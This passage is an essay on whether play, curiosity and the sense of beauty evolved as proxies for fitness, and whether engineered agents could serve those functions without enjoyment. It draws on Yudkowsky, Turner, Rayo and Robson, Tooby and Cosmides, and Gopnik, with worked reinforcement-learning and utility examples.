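# Why evolution made play, beauty and discovery enjoyable, and whether designed minds need the enjoyment

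## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

People often play games, look at beautiful things and find things out just because they enjoy it. One evolutionary explanation is that ancestors who enjoyed these activities left more descendants than those who did not. An argument about designed minds starts from this explanation. If enjoyment evolved because it led animals to behave in useful ways, then an engineer who can produce the same behaviour another way does not need to build in enjoyment.

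A lion cub wrestles because wrestling is fun. *The evolutionary case for a little roughhousing* (Dingfelder, 2025) describes a cub named Meg, whom the ethologist (a scientist who studies animal behaviour) Gordon Burghardt kept at his home about fifty years ago. When a neighbour's dog wandered into the yard, Meg laid a paw on its back. The dog made the bow with which dogs invite play, then ran off with Meg behind it. Such play burns energy and can attract predators, so young animals need some motive to keep doing it. Two of the researchers Dingfelder interviewed doubt that play fighting is practice for fighting, and think it trains judgement and the control of fear. The argument depends only on play having had some benefit.

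*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that practises because its program schedules practice, though nobody built enjoyment into the program. The robot is Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm. During "task time" it works on a goal a person has given it, such as clearing a table. During "free time" it has no assigned goal, and the program selects a skill to practise. The program estimates how often each skill succeeds, predicts how much one more round of practice would raise that rate, and calculates how much the improvement would help with the tasks people are likely to set. The robot then practises the skill with the largest predicted benefit, even if it must first carry out as many as 19 skills in a row to get into position for a single sweep. After a few hours of practising alone, it was better at two long household-style tasks.

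A program can also choose practice that brings little early reward, which is roughly what fun seems to do for the cub. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can reach a goal worth 1 with a single skill, or a goal worth 4 with a pair of skills used in sequence. Each skill initially succeeds one time in ten, and each round of practice adds a tenth to its success rate. One round spent on the single skill raises its expected reward to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. One round spent on either skill in the pair raises the pair's expected reward to only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. A program that looks one round ahead will therefore keep practising the single skill and end with a reward of 1. The paper's program plans over all 20 available rounds. Perfecting both skills in the pair takes 18 rounds, so it practises those and ends with a reward of 4.

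O'Reilly's *AI's desire* grants that a program could notice its own failures and put itself back into training, but asks whether a robot would want to practise just for the sake of it. Defenders of the argument reply that the robot doesn't need to want this, and loses nothing by not wanting it.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Enjoyment of play, beauty and discovery exists because it led ancestors to do things that raised their fitness, meaning their expected reproductive success.
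2. Natural selection worked through enjoyment because it could not give creatures the aim of reproducing together with the knowledge to pursue it.
3. A designer can specify the aim or the behaviour directly.
4. Nothing else makes the enjoyment necessary.

Therefore a designed agent can perform the useful functions that play, curiosity and the sense of beauty serve in humans, without enjoying any of it.

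The usual example is sugar. An animal that eats sweet food in autumn can store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Hardly any animal could work out those steps, and none had to, because apples taste good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses this example in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. He contrasts the apple-eater with an imaginary creature born wanting to reproduce and knowing that fatty food usually helps it do so. It would eat without any appetite for food, and would stop eating fat if it learned that fat no longer helped. Yudkowsky thinks that such a creature is possible in principle but that evolution could not have built it. He thinks a human engineer would have chosen this simpler design from the start.

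The conclusion depends on the premise that nothing else makes the enjoyment necessary. Someone could accept the argument's claims about evolution and engineers and still hold that an agent with little memory or computing power does better if it likes the means for their own sake. Someone else might hold that any signal able to motivate an agent is already a felt pleasure. If either view is correct, the conclusion doesn't follow.

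The conclusion itself concerns what is possible. It leaves an engineer free to build a robot that enjoys its practice, supposing anyone knows how.

Many people who make the argument also claim that agents without the enjoyment would do *at least as well* as agents with it. This is a stronger claim than that a substitute could do the job, since a substitute could do it badly or inefficiently. These people reason that enjoyment wastes effort. A person who loves puzzles will spend some evenings on useless ones, whereas an agent that solves a puzzle only when the answer is worth having can use that time for something else. If the claim is right, designers who want performance have no reason to include the enjoyment, and competition would not favor agents that have it. Agents able to alter themselves might also drop it, so it might disappear altogether.

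Yudkowsky's essay contains most of the argument. He and Nate Soares apply it to curiosity in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2004, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had outlined futures in which competition eliminates fun. The argument matters to people who value play, beauty and discovery because it implies that a civilisation could be clever and successful, and keep making discoveries, even if nobody in it enjoyed any of them.

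### The terms

Why a behaviour evolved and what moves the animal now are separate questions. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky points out that human taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat when both were scarce. Calories are no longer scarce in rich countries, but the taste buds are the same. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, and the person eating it wants the taste. People evolved to like that taste because it helped their ancestors leave descendants, but descendants are no part of what the person eating wants. The cub likewise plays because it enjoys playing, even though the enjoyment evolved because it helped its ancestors leave descendants.

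Sweetness is a *proxy*, which here means something that natural selection or a maker causes an agent to want because it usually leads to what selection or the maker favours. An agent can get the proxy without that result, as people do when they eat ice cream or have sex using birth control.

*Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?* (2001), an essay in evolutionary psychology, sorts the features of a mind into adaptations, by-products and noise. An adaptation exists because selection favoured what it does, and the essay's example is the fear of venomous snakes. A by-product has no useful effect of its own but accompanies a feature that does, as avoidance of harmless snakes accompanies that fear. Noise consists of features produced by chance. To say that people enjoy beauty *because* the enjoyment raised their ancestors' fitness is to call the enjoyment an adaptation. A claim of this kind is about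 history, and it could be true for play and false for music.

*Intrinsic and instrumental value.* An agent gives a thing intrinsic value (some authors say "terminal value") when it values the thing for its own sake, and instrumental value when it values the thing because it leads to something else the agent wants. Opening a car door has instrumental value because it lets people get into the car, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that it would be odd to wish for a drug that made opening it a delight. Many people value learning intrinsically, and would go on learning even if it led to nothing else they wanted. One activity can have both kinds of value for the same person. For example, a chemist may love finding things out and also need the results to meet a deadline.

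Soares, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, complains that people use "curiosity" to run together three things: the fun that humans care about for its own sake, the drive that evolution used to produce certain behaviour, and the behaviour itself, which helps anyone who wants to understand the world. An agent that needs the behaviour may not need the drive, let alone the fun. Much the same distinctions apply to "play" and "beauty". For example, wrestling, the urge to wrestle and the enjoyment of it are separate things, even if they always occur together in a cub.

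*Reward function and value function.* Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens to the agent, and learning tries to increase the total. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In symbols, the value of a situation $s$ is

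$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\,]$$

where $r_1$ is the reward at the next step, $r_2$ the reward at the step after it, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

One of the experiments of Vats and colleagues has a robot making breakfast, with a task reward of 1 for toast and 2 for hot oatmeal. Suppose that a learning robot earns the 2 only when the oatmeal is done, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. A situation one certain step from finished oatmeal has a value of 2. A situation two certain steps away has a value of 1.8, although the step out of it earns no reward at all. Getting the microwave door open can therefore have a high value to the robot and no reward attached. In an animal the sweet taste would correspond to the reward, and the sight of an apple tree, once the animal knows about apples, to a situation of high value. (Neither term means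 the same as "what the agent values". Whether a trained agent cares about its reward, or about something that went along with reward during training, is a further question.)

Felt pleasure is enjoyment as a conscious experience. A motivating signal can have the same effect on behaviour, making an agent more likely to repeat an action, but whether anything that has this effect must also be felt is an open question. *Back to the Future*, a 2019 review of wolf behaviour, reports a suggestion by the researchers Held and Špinka that play produces pleasure through opioids, morphine-like chemicals made by the body, so that the better animals feel, the more they play. That loop has a chemical part and an experienced part. An engineer could copy the causal part in a machine, as a number that rises after a successful grasp and makes similar grasps more frequent, but we can't tell from that description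 whether the machine feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that pain itself began as a reflex that jerked a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain. They also give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players and is, they say, neither happy nor sad.

### What "specify directly" can mean

The premise about designers is that they can specify the aim or the behaviour directly. That description covers three quite different engineering approaches, and the practising Spot robot uses a little of each.

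The engineer can *script the behaviour*. Kumar and colleagues wrote the practice loop themselves. The robot picks a skill, gets to a place where it can start it, tries it once, records the result, and repeats until free time runs out. The machine needs no aim of its own, because the aim stays with the programmer. But Geffner (2018) recounts in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that, in the early decades of AI, programs written by hand tended to fail in situations their programmers had not foreseen.

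Another way is to *give the agent a goal and let it plan*. A planner is a program that computes a course of action from a goal and a model, which describes the available actions and what each one does. Spot uses a planner to combine its skills into a sequence. This is the closest engineering comes to Yudkowsky's imaginary creature, which has an explicit aim and explicit knowledge, and values everything else as a means. Geffner notes that all the standard kinds of model are intractable in general, meaning that the time a complete search takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Somebody also has to supply the model, and Kumar and colleagues wrote the planner's descriptions of the skills by hand.

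Finally, the engineer can *give a reward and let the agent learn*. Spot learns a little, using its record of successes and failures to improve its choice of where to grip or how fast to sweep, but most of its behaviour still comes from the script and the planner. A *trained agent* in the full sense learns its behaviour without a programmer writing it out, and may not plan at all. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) uses the word "controller" for an agent that selects actions without a model and so without a plan. A controller can act in surroundings it knows nothing about, but it has to explore them.

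The word "directly" fits this last method least well. The engineer chooses the reward, and training determines what the agent does and what it values, if it values anything. Natural selection did something similar with sugar. It made sugar taste sweet, and each animal had to find the apples itself. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that language models, which are produced by training, may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

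## Play, beauty and discovery: what it means to call their enjoyment a proxy

Premise 1 holds that the enjoyment of play, beauty and discovery evolved because it raised fitness. Showing this requires showing, first, that the enjoyment is built in. If each child learned to enjoy exploring because exploring had often led to food, selection would have needed to build only the liking for food. Second, the enjoyment must drive the behaviour, so that animals explore or play because it is rewarding, rather than for some other reason while happening to find it pleasant. Third, the behaviour must have raised fitness in the conditions in which it evolved.

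The evidence is best for discovery, where experimenters have tested whether the motive is learned. For play, the motive is obvious but the benefit is uncertain. For beauty, even two leading defenders of an evolutionary function treat the view that it has none as the default.

### Discovery

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow argued that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things. His rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles for no food reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain why this mattered to psychologists in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Clark Hull's theory of motivation, one of the most influential, held that bodily needs produce a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that animals repeat whatever reduces a drive. Anything that regularly comes before the relief then becomes rewarding too, and is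 called a secondary reinforcer. On Hull's theory, a monkey could like fiddling with a latch only because fiddling had earlier led to food or some other relief.

Other experiments made this hard to believe. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. Rats also crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The hungry rats are especially awkward for Hull. If exploring attracts a rat only as a sign of food to come, it is odd that exploring should win when the food is already there. (What an animal will work for and what it enjoys can differ, so all this is only indirect evidence of pleasure.)

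A learned reward also fades in a way that the appeal of exploring does not. Suppose that a click always comes just before food. The animal comes to expect food at the click, and will then work to hear the click. So the click has a high value but no reward attached to it. Now the experimenter keeps playing the click and stops the food. On a simple standard model of learning, the animal's estimate $V$ of what the click is worth moves a little way, each time, towards what actually followed:

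$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed the click, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If food is worth 1, $V$ starts at 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then ten clicks without food bring $V$ down to about 0.35, and thirty bring it down to about 0.04. The click keeps its appeal only if food follows it again at least some of the time. Experimenters found that the chance to explore went on motivating animals even when no food followed. The natural explanation is that exploring is itself a reward, so the animal has no failed prediction to correct. A monkey that tired of one puzzle would still fit this explanation if a new puzzle attracted it.

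Children's early exploration supports the same conclusion, because it begins very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to anything. Singh and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who thought that this early start, together with findings about the conditions that govern exploration, made it increasingly unlikely that curiosity derived from hunger, thirst, sexual appetite, pain or the fear of pain. Fear is on the list because an animal might inspect a strange place only to make sure that nothing there would hurt it.

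Singh and colleagues think suitably cautious exploration clearly helps animals to survive, since an animal that knows its surroundings can forage efficiently and escape when it has to. They call it only likely that evolution made exploration, play and discovery pleasant *because* these contributed to reproductive success. That caution seems right. Experiments with bar-pressing and electrified grids show that the motive to explore is strong, and its early start and persistence suggest that it is built in, but these experiments don't measure whether the more curious animals left more offspring.

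Besides wanting to explore new surroundings, people want to know why things happen. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in "Explanation as Orgasm and the Drive for Causal Knowledge", a chapter of Keil and Wilson's *Explanation and Cognition* (2000), that explanation is to theory formation as orgasm is to reproduction. She thinks humans have a special system for building "causal maps", which represent what causes what, and she compares these with the spatial maps some animals build. A rat that has explored a maze for no immediate gain can later find food there from a new starting point. Similarly, someone who knows what causes what can copy another person's solution, or put a tool to a new use, without trial and error.

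The gain from exploring may come long afterward, so children need some reason to explore now. Gopnik finds that reason in two feelings, the unsettling "hmm" of meeting something one can't explain and the satisfying "aha" of finding the explanation. She says that, in evolutionary terms, we have the satisfaction so that we will form theories, even though it seems to us that we form theories to get explanations.

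Much of Gopnik's evidence comes from watching small children. Babies put enormous energy into reaching lightbulbs and lipstick, even when adults work hard to keep them away. At fifteen months they love dropping spoons, which she connects with their changing idea of space. She interprets the "terrible twos" as experiments on how one person's desires differ from another's, which children continue even though they immediately enrage their mothers. Children who are halfway through revising a theory often frown and look distressed during her experiments, while children who have just formed one often show intense joy at problems related to it.

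The faces suggest that the feelings accompany inquiry, and the two-year-old's persistence suggests that something besides the ordinary rewards drives it. But Gopnik describes her hypotheses as still untested, and she assumes that children revise their beliefs much as scientists do, a wider theory she admits is controversial. A commentary called *Explanations as orgasms* agrees with her that psychologists have neglected the "hmm" and the "aha" but finds the picture of children as little scientists implausible. Premise 1 doesn't depend on that picture. It requires only that the feelings are built in and make children inquire, and that the inquiry has been useful. Liquin (2020), in a review of children's curiosity about explanations, also treats this curiosity as a drive that includes a feeling, and holds that the theories children build by seeking explanations help them predict events and intervene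 in them.

Gopnik insists that the feeling of discovery and its function can each occur without the other. A mystic may have the whole "aha" with nothing explained, and a solution that seemed brilliant in the middle of the night may turn out to be wrong when its owner rereads it. A scientist who cares only about the Nobel prize may form a good theory without any joy of discovery, and scientists working in many places may collectively reach the right answer without any of them having the feeling. She mentions automated theorem provers as another possible case. Discovery without the feeling bears on whether designed minds need the enjoyment, but the human examples give only limited support to the idea that they don't. The scientist who wants the prize still has a motive, and may have learned to think as a child who enjoyed it.

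Boredom seems to be the unpleasant counterpart of curiosity. Animals and people constantly have to choose between doing what they know works and trying something that might work better. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom helps with this choice by making it unpleasant to stay where there is nothing to learn. In three experiments, the researchers varied how much information people could get from their surroundings while doing a task. People were more bored where there was little useful information, and those who were more bored explored more. This fits the idea that boredom pushes people to explore, but it is a correlation, and restless people might be prone to both. The paper also leaves open whether people came to value information for its own sake through evolution or during their individual development. It is therefore a reasonable guess that boredom evolved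 as a signal, but these experiments don't test it.

### Play

Cubs and children clearly want to play, but what they get from it is much less clear. In *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides suggest that play helps to build the brain. They think a mental capacity can run in a functional mode, where it does the job it evolved for, as when someone uses language to tell a friend something, or in an organisational mode, where it puts itself in order, as when a baby babbles. Learning to flee from real predators would be dangerous, so an animal learns by chasing and being chased in play. Play looks pointless to someone watching because its benefit is inside the animal's head and comes later.

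On this account, enjoyment gets the young animal to do the work early. Tooby and Cosmides expect the enjoyment to be strongest when the animal is safe, fed and free of more pressing tasks, and stronger in the young, who have longer to benefit from a better-organised brain. Everyday experience of kittens and children fits this, but most other theories on which play has a delayed benefit would predict the same pattern, and the benefit might be something other than the skill the game resembles.

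The best evidence that play is built in comes from pretending. Tooby and Cosmides report that pretend play appears at around eighteen months in all normally developing children, in every culture. Some autistic children with a normal IQ cannot pretend, while some children with very severe cognitive impairments can, which suggests that pretending depends on its own machinery and isn't just a product of general intelligence. That machinery also has to keep the pretence apart from what the child believes, so that a child who talks into a banana doesn't conclude that bananas are telephones. Tooby and Cosmides reason that selection does not assemble anything so elaborate without some benefit, yet they call the benefit "a major mystery". Their argument from design is fairly good, but it is no substitute for comparing the offspring of animals that played more with those of animals that played less.

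### Beauty

Tooby and Cosmides extend the same idea to beauty. They propose as a general rule that people find a thing beautiful when its features meant, in the environment where humans evolved, that it was worth attending to for a long time even without a practical reason. They exclude practical reasons because those seem to work through a different part of the mind. Mark Twain, for example, complained that the Mississippi lost its beauty for him once he had learned to read it as a pilot.

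They concede that the formula tells us little by itself, because beautiful things have nothing else in common, so faces, landscapes and the sounds of speech each need their own theory. They suggest, for example, that stars, fire, rain and running water serve as test patterns. These have always looked or sounded much the same, so the brain can carry an inborn model of them, compare it with what we see and hear, and use the difference to correct the senses. We notice only the pleasure of watching the fire burn down. The idea is ingenious, but they present it as their opinion and report no experiment on it.

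Tooby and Cosmides's most interesting evidence is about fiction. Most people don't prefer textbooks to novels or documentaries to feature films, as we would expect if they had simply evolved an appetite for accurate information. Yet they do care about truth, since nobody would read the *Wall Street Journal* if its numbers were known to be false. The usual dislike of falsehood seems to be switched off for stories. Stories can also cause fear without the usual action, as when a lion on a cinema screen terrifies the audience but nobody runs. Tooby and Cosmides take this selectivity as a sign of design. They think that stories let people practise for situations that would be rare or dangerous in life, and that the mind keeps the general lesson and discards the details. A reader of *King Lear* can learn from Cordelia that people who make little show of devotion may still be devoted, without concluding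 anything about women named Cordelia.

The rival view is that the pleasure people take in art is a by-product. Steven Pinker, its best-known advocate, describes many of the arts as technologies that "pick the locks" on the brain's pleasure circuits. Selection made us enjoy making sense of a scene and take an interest in language and other people, because all of that was useful. Artists then found ways to trigger the pleasure without the use. According to the National Humanities Center's *The Adaptive Function of Literature and the Other Arts* (2009), Pinker compares the arts to pornography, psychoactive drugs and cheesecake. People like cheesecake because their ancestors evolved a taste for fat and sugar, not because ancestors who ate cheesecake had more children. Pinker allows that stories might carry some useful information, such as plans for dealing with practical problems. His view is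 attractive because it explains many familiar features of painting, music and literature by abilities that everyone agrees were useful, without positing a benefit that nobody has found.

Tooby and Cosmides used to hold this view, and for years their lectures used the arts as a stock example of a by-product. They still call it the default hypothesis, with a great deal of logic and evidence behind it, and they accept that it explains much about the arts, but deny that it explains everything. Their point about fiction does seem hard for the by-product view to explain, but that difficulty is not yet evidence of a fitness benefit, and they say the benefit remains obscure. Premise 1 is therefore uncertain for beauty. It is probably true of some kinds and false of others, and is more likely to be true of delight in a fertile landscape or a healthy face than of delight in a fugue.

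This does not weaken the argument much. If enjoying music never served a useful function, an engineer has no function to reproduce and even less reason to build in the enjoyment.

### Carrying out adaptations

An animal's enjoyments evolved because they raised fitness, but the animal need not be pursuing fitness, any more than someone eating ice cream is. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which takes its title from a remark by Tooby and Cosmides, Yudkowsky argues that organisms carry out their adaptations, whatever those adaptations now lead to. He compares organisms to a toaster, which was designed to make toast but contains none of its designer's intelligence and will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf.

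The rest of the remark, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, gives the reason. Natural selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to what a particular situation requires. It can only make some inherited traits more common than others, according to how well they worked on average in the past. In the wiki's example, if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who had eaten too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but they don't.

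An animal can still be clever about getting what it likes. *Willpower, Human and Machine* has the example of someone who opens the fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution supplied the hunger, and the person worked out the fridge. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes the arrangement as a reward with a long-distance connection to reproduction and a short-distance connection to behaviour. The short connection is sturdy, since eating the apple produces the taste at once. The long one has many steps, and it can break at any of them without the animal noticing any change in the taste. (Why selection rewarded the near end of the chain is a separate question, and the subject of premise 2.)

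A taste for sweet food stopped favoring reproduction once sugar was no longer scarce. Sweetness passes the earlier tests fairly well. Singh and colleagues note that animals have taste preferences from early infancy, keep them when they aren't hungry, and eagerly eat food that meets no bodily need. The taste for sweetness became common because, while sugar was scarce, it led to more descendants. In Yudkowsky's modern example, it has the opposite result: a taste for chocolate leads to a plan to get chocolate, then to eating it, gaining weight, having fewer dates and so leaving fewer descendants. Overeating hasn't been a problem for long enough for selection to change the taste much.

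With contraception, people deliberately break the connection between sexual pleasure and reproduction. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that the brain doesn't check whether sex can lead to a child before it allows the pleasure. People who know how reproduction works use that knowledge to have the pleasure without the pregnancy, whereas a creature that cared about fitness would use it to reproduce. People who eat sweet food might want descendants and be misled by what modern shops sell, but that can't explain couples who use contraception to have no children at all.

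People can also enjoy play, beauty and discovery without getting their benefits. Gopnik thinks that magical and mythical explanations may satisfy the drive to explain while leaving people with a false picture of the world, which she compares to having sex on the pill. Tooby and Cosmides allow that many modern entertainments may train nothing useful, much as food manufacturers can keep a flavour after removing the nutrients it used to signal. They note that many films are about chases, predators and blood revenge, which would make more sense as preparation for ancestral life than for life in a society with police.

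Cases like these are good evidence of what motivates people now. Someone who does crosswords for fifty years, with no thought of descendants, does them for the enjoyment. But we can't infer much from such cases about why the enjoyment evolved, because people would act the same way if it were a by-product. Someone eating cheesecake, for example, also wants the taste and has no thought of fitness.

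Yudkowsky observes that people are more curious about some things than others, and that particular features of a problem trigger their curiosity. He thinks this selectivity reflects which kinds of inquiry went with leaving more descendants. If he is right, curiosity contains information about what is worth investigating, but people can't consult or correct that information. They find one question fascinating and another dull, and the fascination can continue even when the answer is of no use to anyone.

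## Why natural selection rewards the means and not only the end

An animal that wanted only descendants, and knew how to get them, would have no use for a taste for apples. Premise 2 holds that natural selection could not produce such an animal. Three separate obstacles might have prevented it:

- *Access.* Wanting descendants takes a concept of descendants. A brain has to learn that concept, and the genome may have no way to attach a desire to something learned.
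- *Ignorance.* An animal could want descendants and have no idea that fat eaten in October makes them more likely.
- *Computation.* An animal could have the desire and all the relevant facts, and still be unable to work out which of its many possible courses of action is best.

An engineer might face one of these obstacles but not the others, so the argument about designed minds depends on which of them led natural selection to reward the means.

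### Attaching a desire to a learned concept

Genes lay down the plan of a brain before it has learned anything. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that this severely limits what genes can make a person want. Turner first considers engineers who want to train an artificial neural network to value trees. The network will learn some concept of a tree, but nobody can predict before training which connections will encode it, so nobody can write a program in advance that finds the concept and attaches a value to it. Turner argues that genes face the same problem with death, family or status. They can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death, because the thought won't form at a predictable place in the brain.

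Genes can use signals that arrive at a fixed place. For example, Turner allows that genes could wire a crude detector of cute faces to the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina, and have it trigger a reward. Sweetness presumably works in much the same way, since its signal comes from the tongue. But no signal from the tongue or the eye marks an act as good for fitness.

Turner doubts that genes can rely on concepts forming in roughly the same place in everyone, because people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit tied to the area where sighted people represent the concept of a person would fail to detect it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. Turner's personal estimate of the chance that evolution found some other way to detect such thoughts, which isn't based on measurement, started at under 4%, rose to 8%, and then fell to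 3%.

The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. A comment on the essay *The heritability of human values* compares about 25,000 human genes with some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is four billion synapses per gene, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. But a short rule can produce very elaborate results. One of Turner's critics points out that a single cell reliably grows into an elephant with roughly a quadrillion cells.

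Other replies propose ways genes might reach a learned concept after all. A newly hatched chick seems to have a simple inborn detector for large moving things that stay nearby. These are almost always its parents, so by following them the chick learns what they look like, and afterwards it follows only them. The commenter who gives this example calls the process "proxy matching". As one would expect, a chick that meets a human or a glider at the wrong moment may follow that instead. Another critic stresses interoception, the brain's sense of the body's own state. Animals had chemical systems for hunger and fear long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those systems will do. On this view, the idea of a dangerous man with a weapon is tied to fear from the time a person learns it. Turner replied that imprinting begins with something the chick can see, and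 asked for evidence that genes can also reach abstract concepts.

Premise 2 can hold whether Turner or his critics are right. Both think that genes work through proxies, but they disagree about how far a proxy can lead. A proxy can lead a chick to a particular parent, and a similar process might lead to love of one's own child. Fitness is harder to reach this way because no shape or bodily state reliably goes with it, and nobody had the concept until biologists invented it. So lack of access probably did keep selection from making fitness an aim, though perhaps not from producing a strong attachment to children. An animal with that attachment would still not know what apples do.

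### What ancestors' experience can add

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the economists Rayo and Robson (2012) ask whether a rational animal would need to want anything else if selection could make it want offspring. They use a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result. The animal chooses the act with the highest expected number.

In Rayo and Robson's model, an animal chooses an act $x$, and its fitness $y=\varphi(x,\sigma)$ depends on the act and on the state of the world $\sigma$, which the animal can't observe. Two kinds of facts give information about $\sigma$. Lasting facts, $s$, have held throughout the species' history, for example that fatty food is a vital source of energy. Local facts, $t$, are those the animal can observe for itself, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. In the model, nature knows $s$ and picks the animal's utility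 function, then the animal observes $t$ and acts. Nature's choice is a metaphor for a long process of trial and error, in which animals whose wants happened to suit the lasting facts left more descendants.

The best act, $x^*(s,t)$, maximises expected fitness given both kinds of fact. The utility function that leads the animal to choose this act depends on whether the animal knows $s$ and whether its wants can change with every local fact.

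| | Wants can change with every local fact | Wants stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **The animal knows $s$** | Wanting offspring alone is enough, and so is hard-wiring | Wanting offspring alone is enough: $U=y$ |
| **The animal doesn't know $s$** | Hard-wiring is enough: $U=1$ for the act $x^*(s,t)$ and 0 for any other | The animal must also value the means: $U=y+\alpha(x,s)$ |

An animal that knows both $s$ and $t$ has all the information there is, and it will choose well if it wants only offspring. Yudkowsky's imaginary creature, which eats because it knows what food is for, is like this. Rayo and Robson think real people know too little to be like this. Nobody is born knowing that the match between her immune system and her mate's affects their children. Instead, mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good.

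An animal that doesn't know $s$ can still choose well if it has a separate want for every situation, so that it wants only the best act in each. Human wants shift a little with circumstances, as when a cold drink is especially pleasant to someone who is too hot. But an animal whose wants all worked this way would be an automaton with no reason to draw conclusions from what it saw. Rayo and Robson suggest that an animal able to draw conclusions is more efficient than one with an immense list of responses, though they admit this is speculative.

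People, on their account, are closest to the remaining case, in which the animal doesn't know $s$ and its wants are fixed. Wanting offspring alone then generally fails, because the animal would make the same choice whatever the lasting facts were. The remedy is

$$U = y + \alpha(x,s)$$

In words, the animal values offspring and also values the act itself, by an amount that depends on the lasting facts. It doesn't have to know those facts. For a single kind of act, such as eating, the extra term is

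$$\alpha(x,s) = -\int_0^{x} \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_x(z,\sigma)\,\big|\,t(z,s)\big]\,dz$$

Here $\varphi_x$ is the change in fitness from doing slightly more of the act, and $t(z,s)$ is the local information that would make $z$ the right amount. An animal that had this information but wanted only offspring might be inclined to do more or less than $z$. The extra want exactly offsets that inclination. The result assumes, among other things, that each further unit of the act brings less benefit than the last, and that higher values of $s$ and $t$ both favour doing more.

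Rayo and Robson's simplest example is easier to follow with some numbers in it. Let $x$ be the kilograms of fat an animal puts on before winter, and let fitness fall with the square of the distance from the ideal amount, so $y=-(x-\sigma)^2$. The history of the species points to $s=10$. This year's signs suggest a mild winter and point to $t=4$. Both are imperfect estimates of $\sigma$, with variances of 1 and 3, so the inherited estimate is three times as precise. Its proper weight is

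$$\lambda=\frac{1/1}{1/1+1/3}=0.75$$

and the best choice is $0.75\times10+0.25\times4=8.5$ kilograms. An animal that wanted only offspring and knew only this year's signs would stop at 4. The utility function that corrects this is

$$U=y-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x-s)^2=y-3(x-10)^2$$

Given what it has seen, the animal now maximises $-(x-4)^2-3(x-10)^2$, and the maximum is at 8.5. At that point its desire for offspring, combined with the signs of a mild winter, pulls it towards eating less with a force of 9 per kilogram, and its liking for fat pulls the other way with a force of 9. (The draft gives a formula for this pull that is too small by a factor of 2. The utility function itself is correct.)

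Over many winters, an animal that relied only on what it saw would lose an average of 3 units of fitness compared with one that always put on the ideal amount. An animal that ignored the signs and always put on $s$ kilograms would lose 1. The animal that wants both offspring and fat would lose 0.75, the smallest loss possible with this information. If the two estimates were equally precise, the 3 in front of the extra term would become 1 and the animal would choose 7 kilograms. If it could see the ideal amount exactly, the extra term would disappear.

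Rayo and Robson remark that hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, though rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers have to cross so many. A strong inherited fear of bears does little harm, since there is almost never a good reason to approach one. But people often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave more of that decision to their judgement.

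The model also covers learning from others. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they quickly acquire one by watching a frightened monkey, and they are much harder to teach to fear flowers this way. In the quadratic example, a second animal should copy the first more closely when inherited information is more precise, because the first animal's behaviour already reflects that information. Each extra unit of the first animal's choice should raise the second's by 0.8 when the variances are 1 and 3, but by only two thirds when they are equal.

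This supports premise 2 less strongly than it may seem to. The model shows that wanting the means works better than wanting only offspring when an animal is ignorant and its wants are fixed. Rayo and Robson exclude the other cases because they don't describe people, but don't show that selection couldn't have produced them. They allow that the method may be "phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry that persisted because it already led hunter-gatherers to the best choices. The model also keeps a direct desire for offspring in the utility function, and if Turner is right about access, selection had trouble producing even that desire.

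Rayo and Robson put more emphasis on ignorance in later versions of the paper. According to a common view, we want a thing in proportion to its contribution to fitness. In April 2013 they called this view "incomplete", because the ideal strength of a want also depends on how ignorant the individual is of the thing's importance. In the April 2014 revision they called it "inaccurate" and wrote that ignorance determines the strength of the want. The 2013 wording fits the 2012 example better, because importance matters there as well as ignorance. If winter fat mattered ten times as much to fitness, the extra term would also be ten times as large.

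The revision also predicts that people today will make systematically biased choices. It uses the model to help explain the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell. The 2012 draft mentioned the transition only as evidence that people will give up offspring for other goods.

### Why selection did not build in the knowledge

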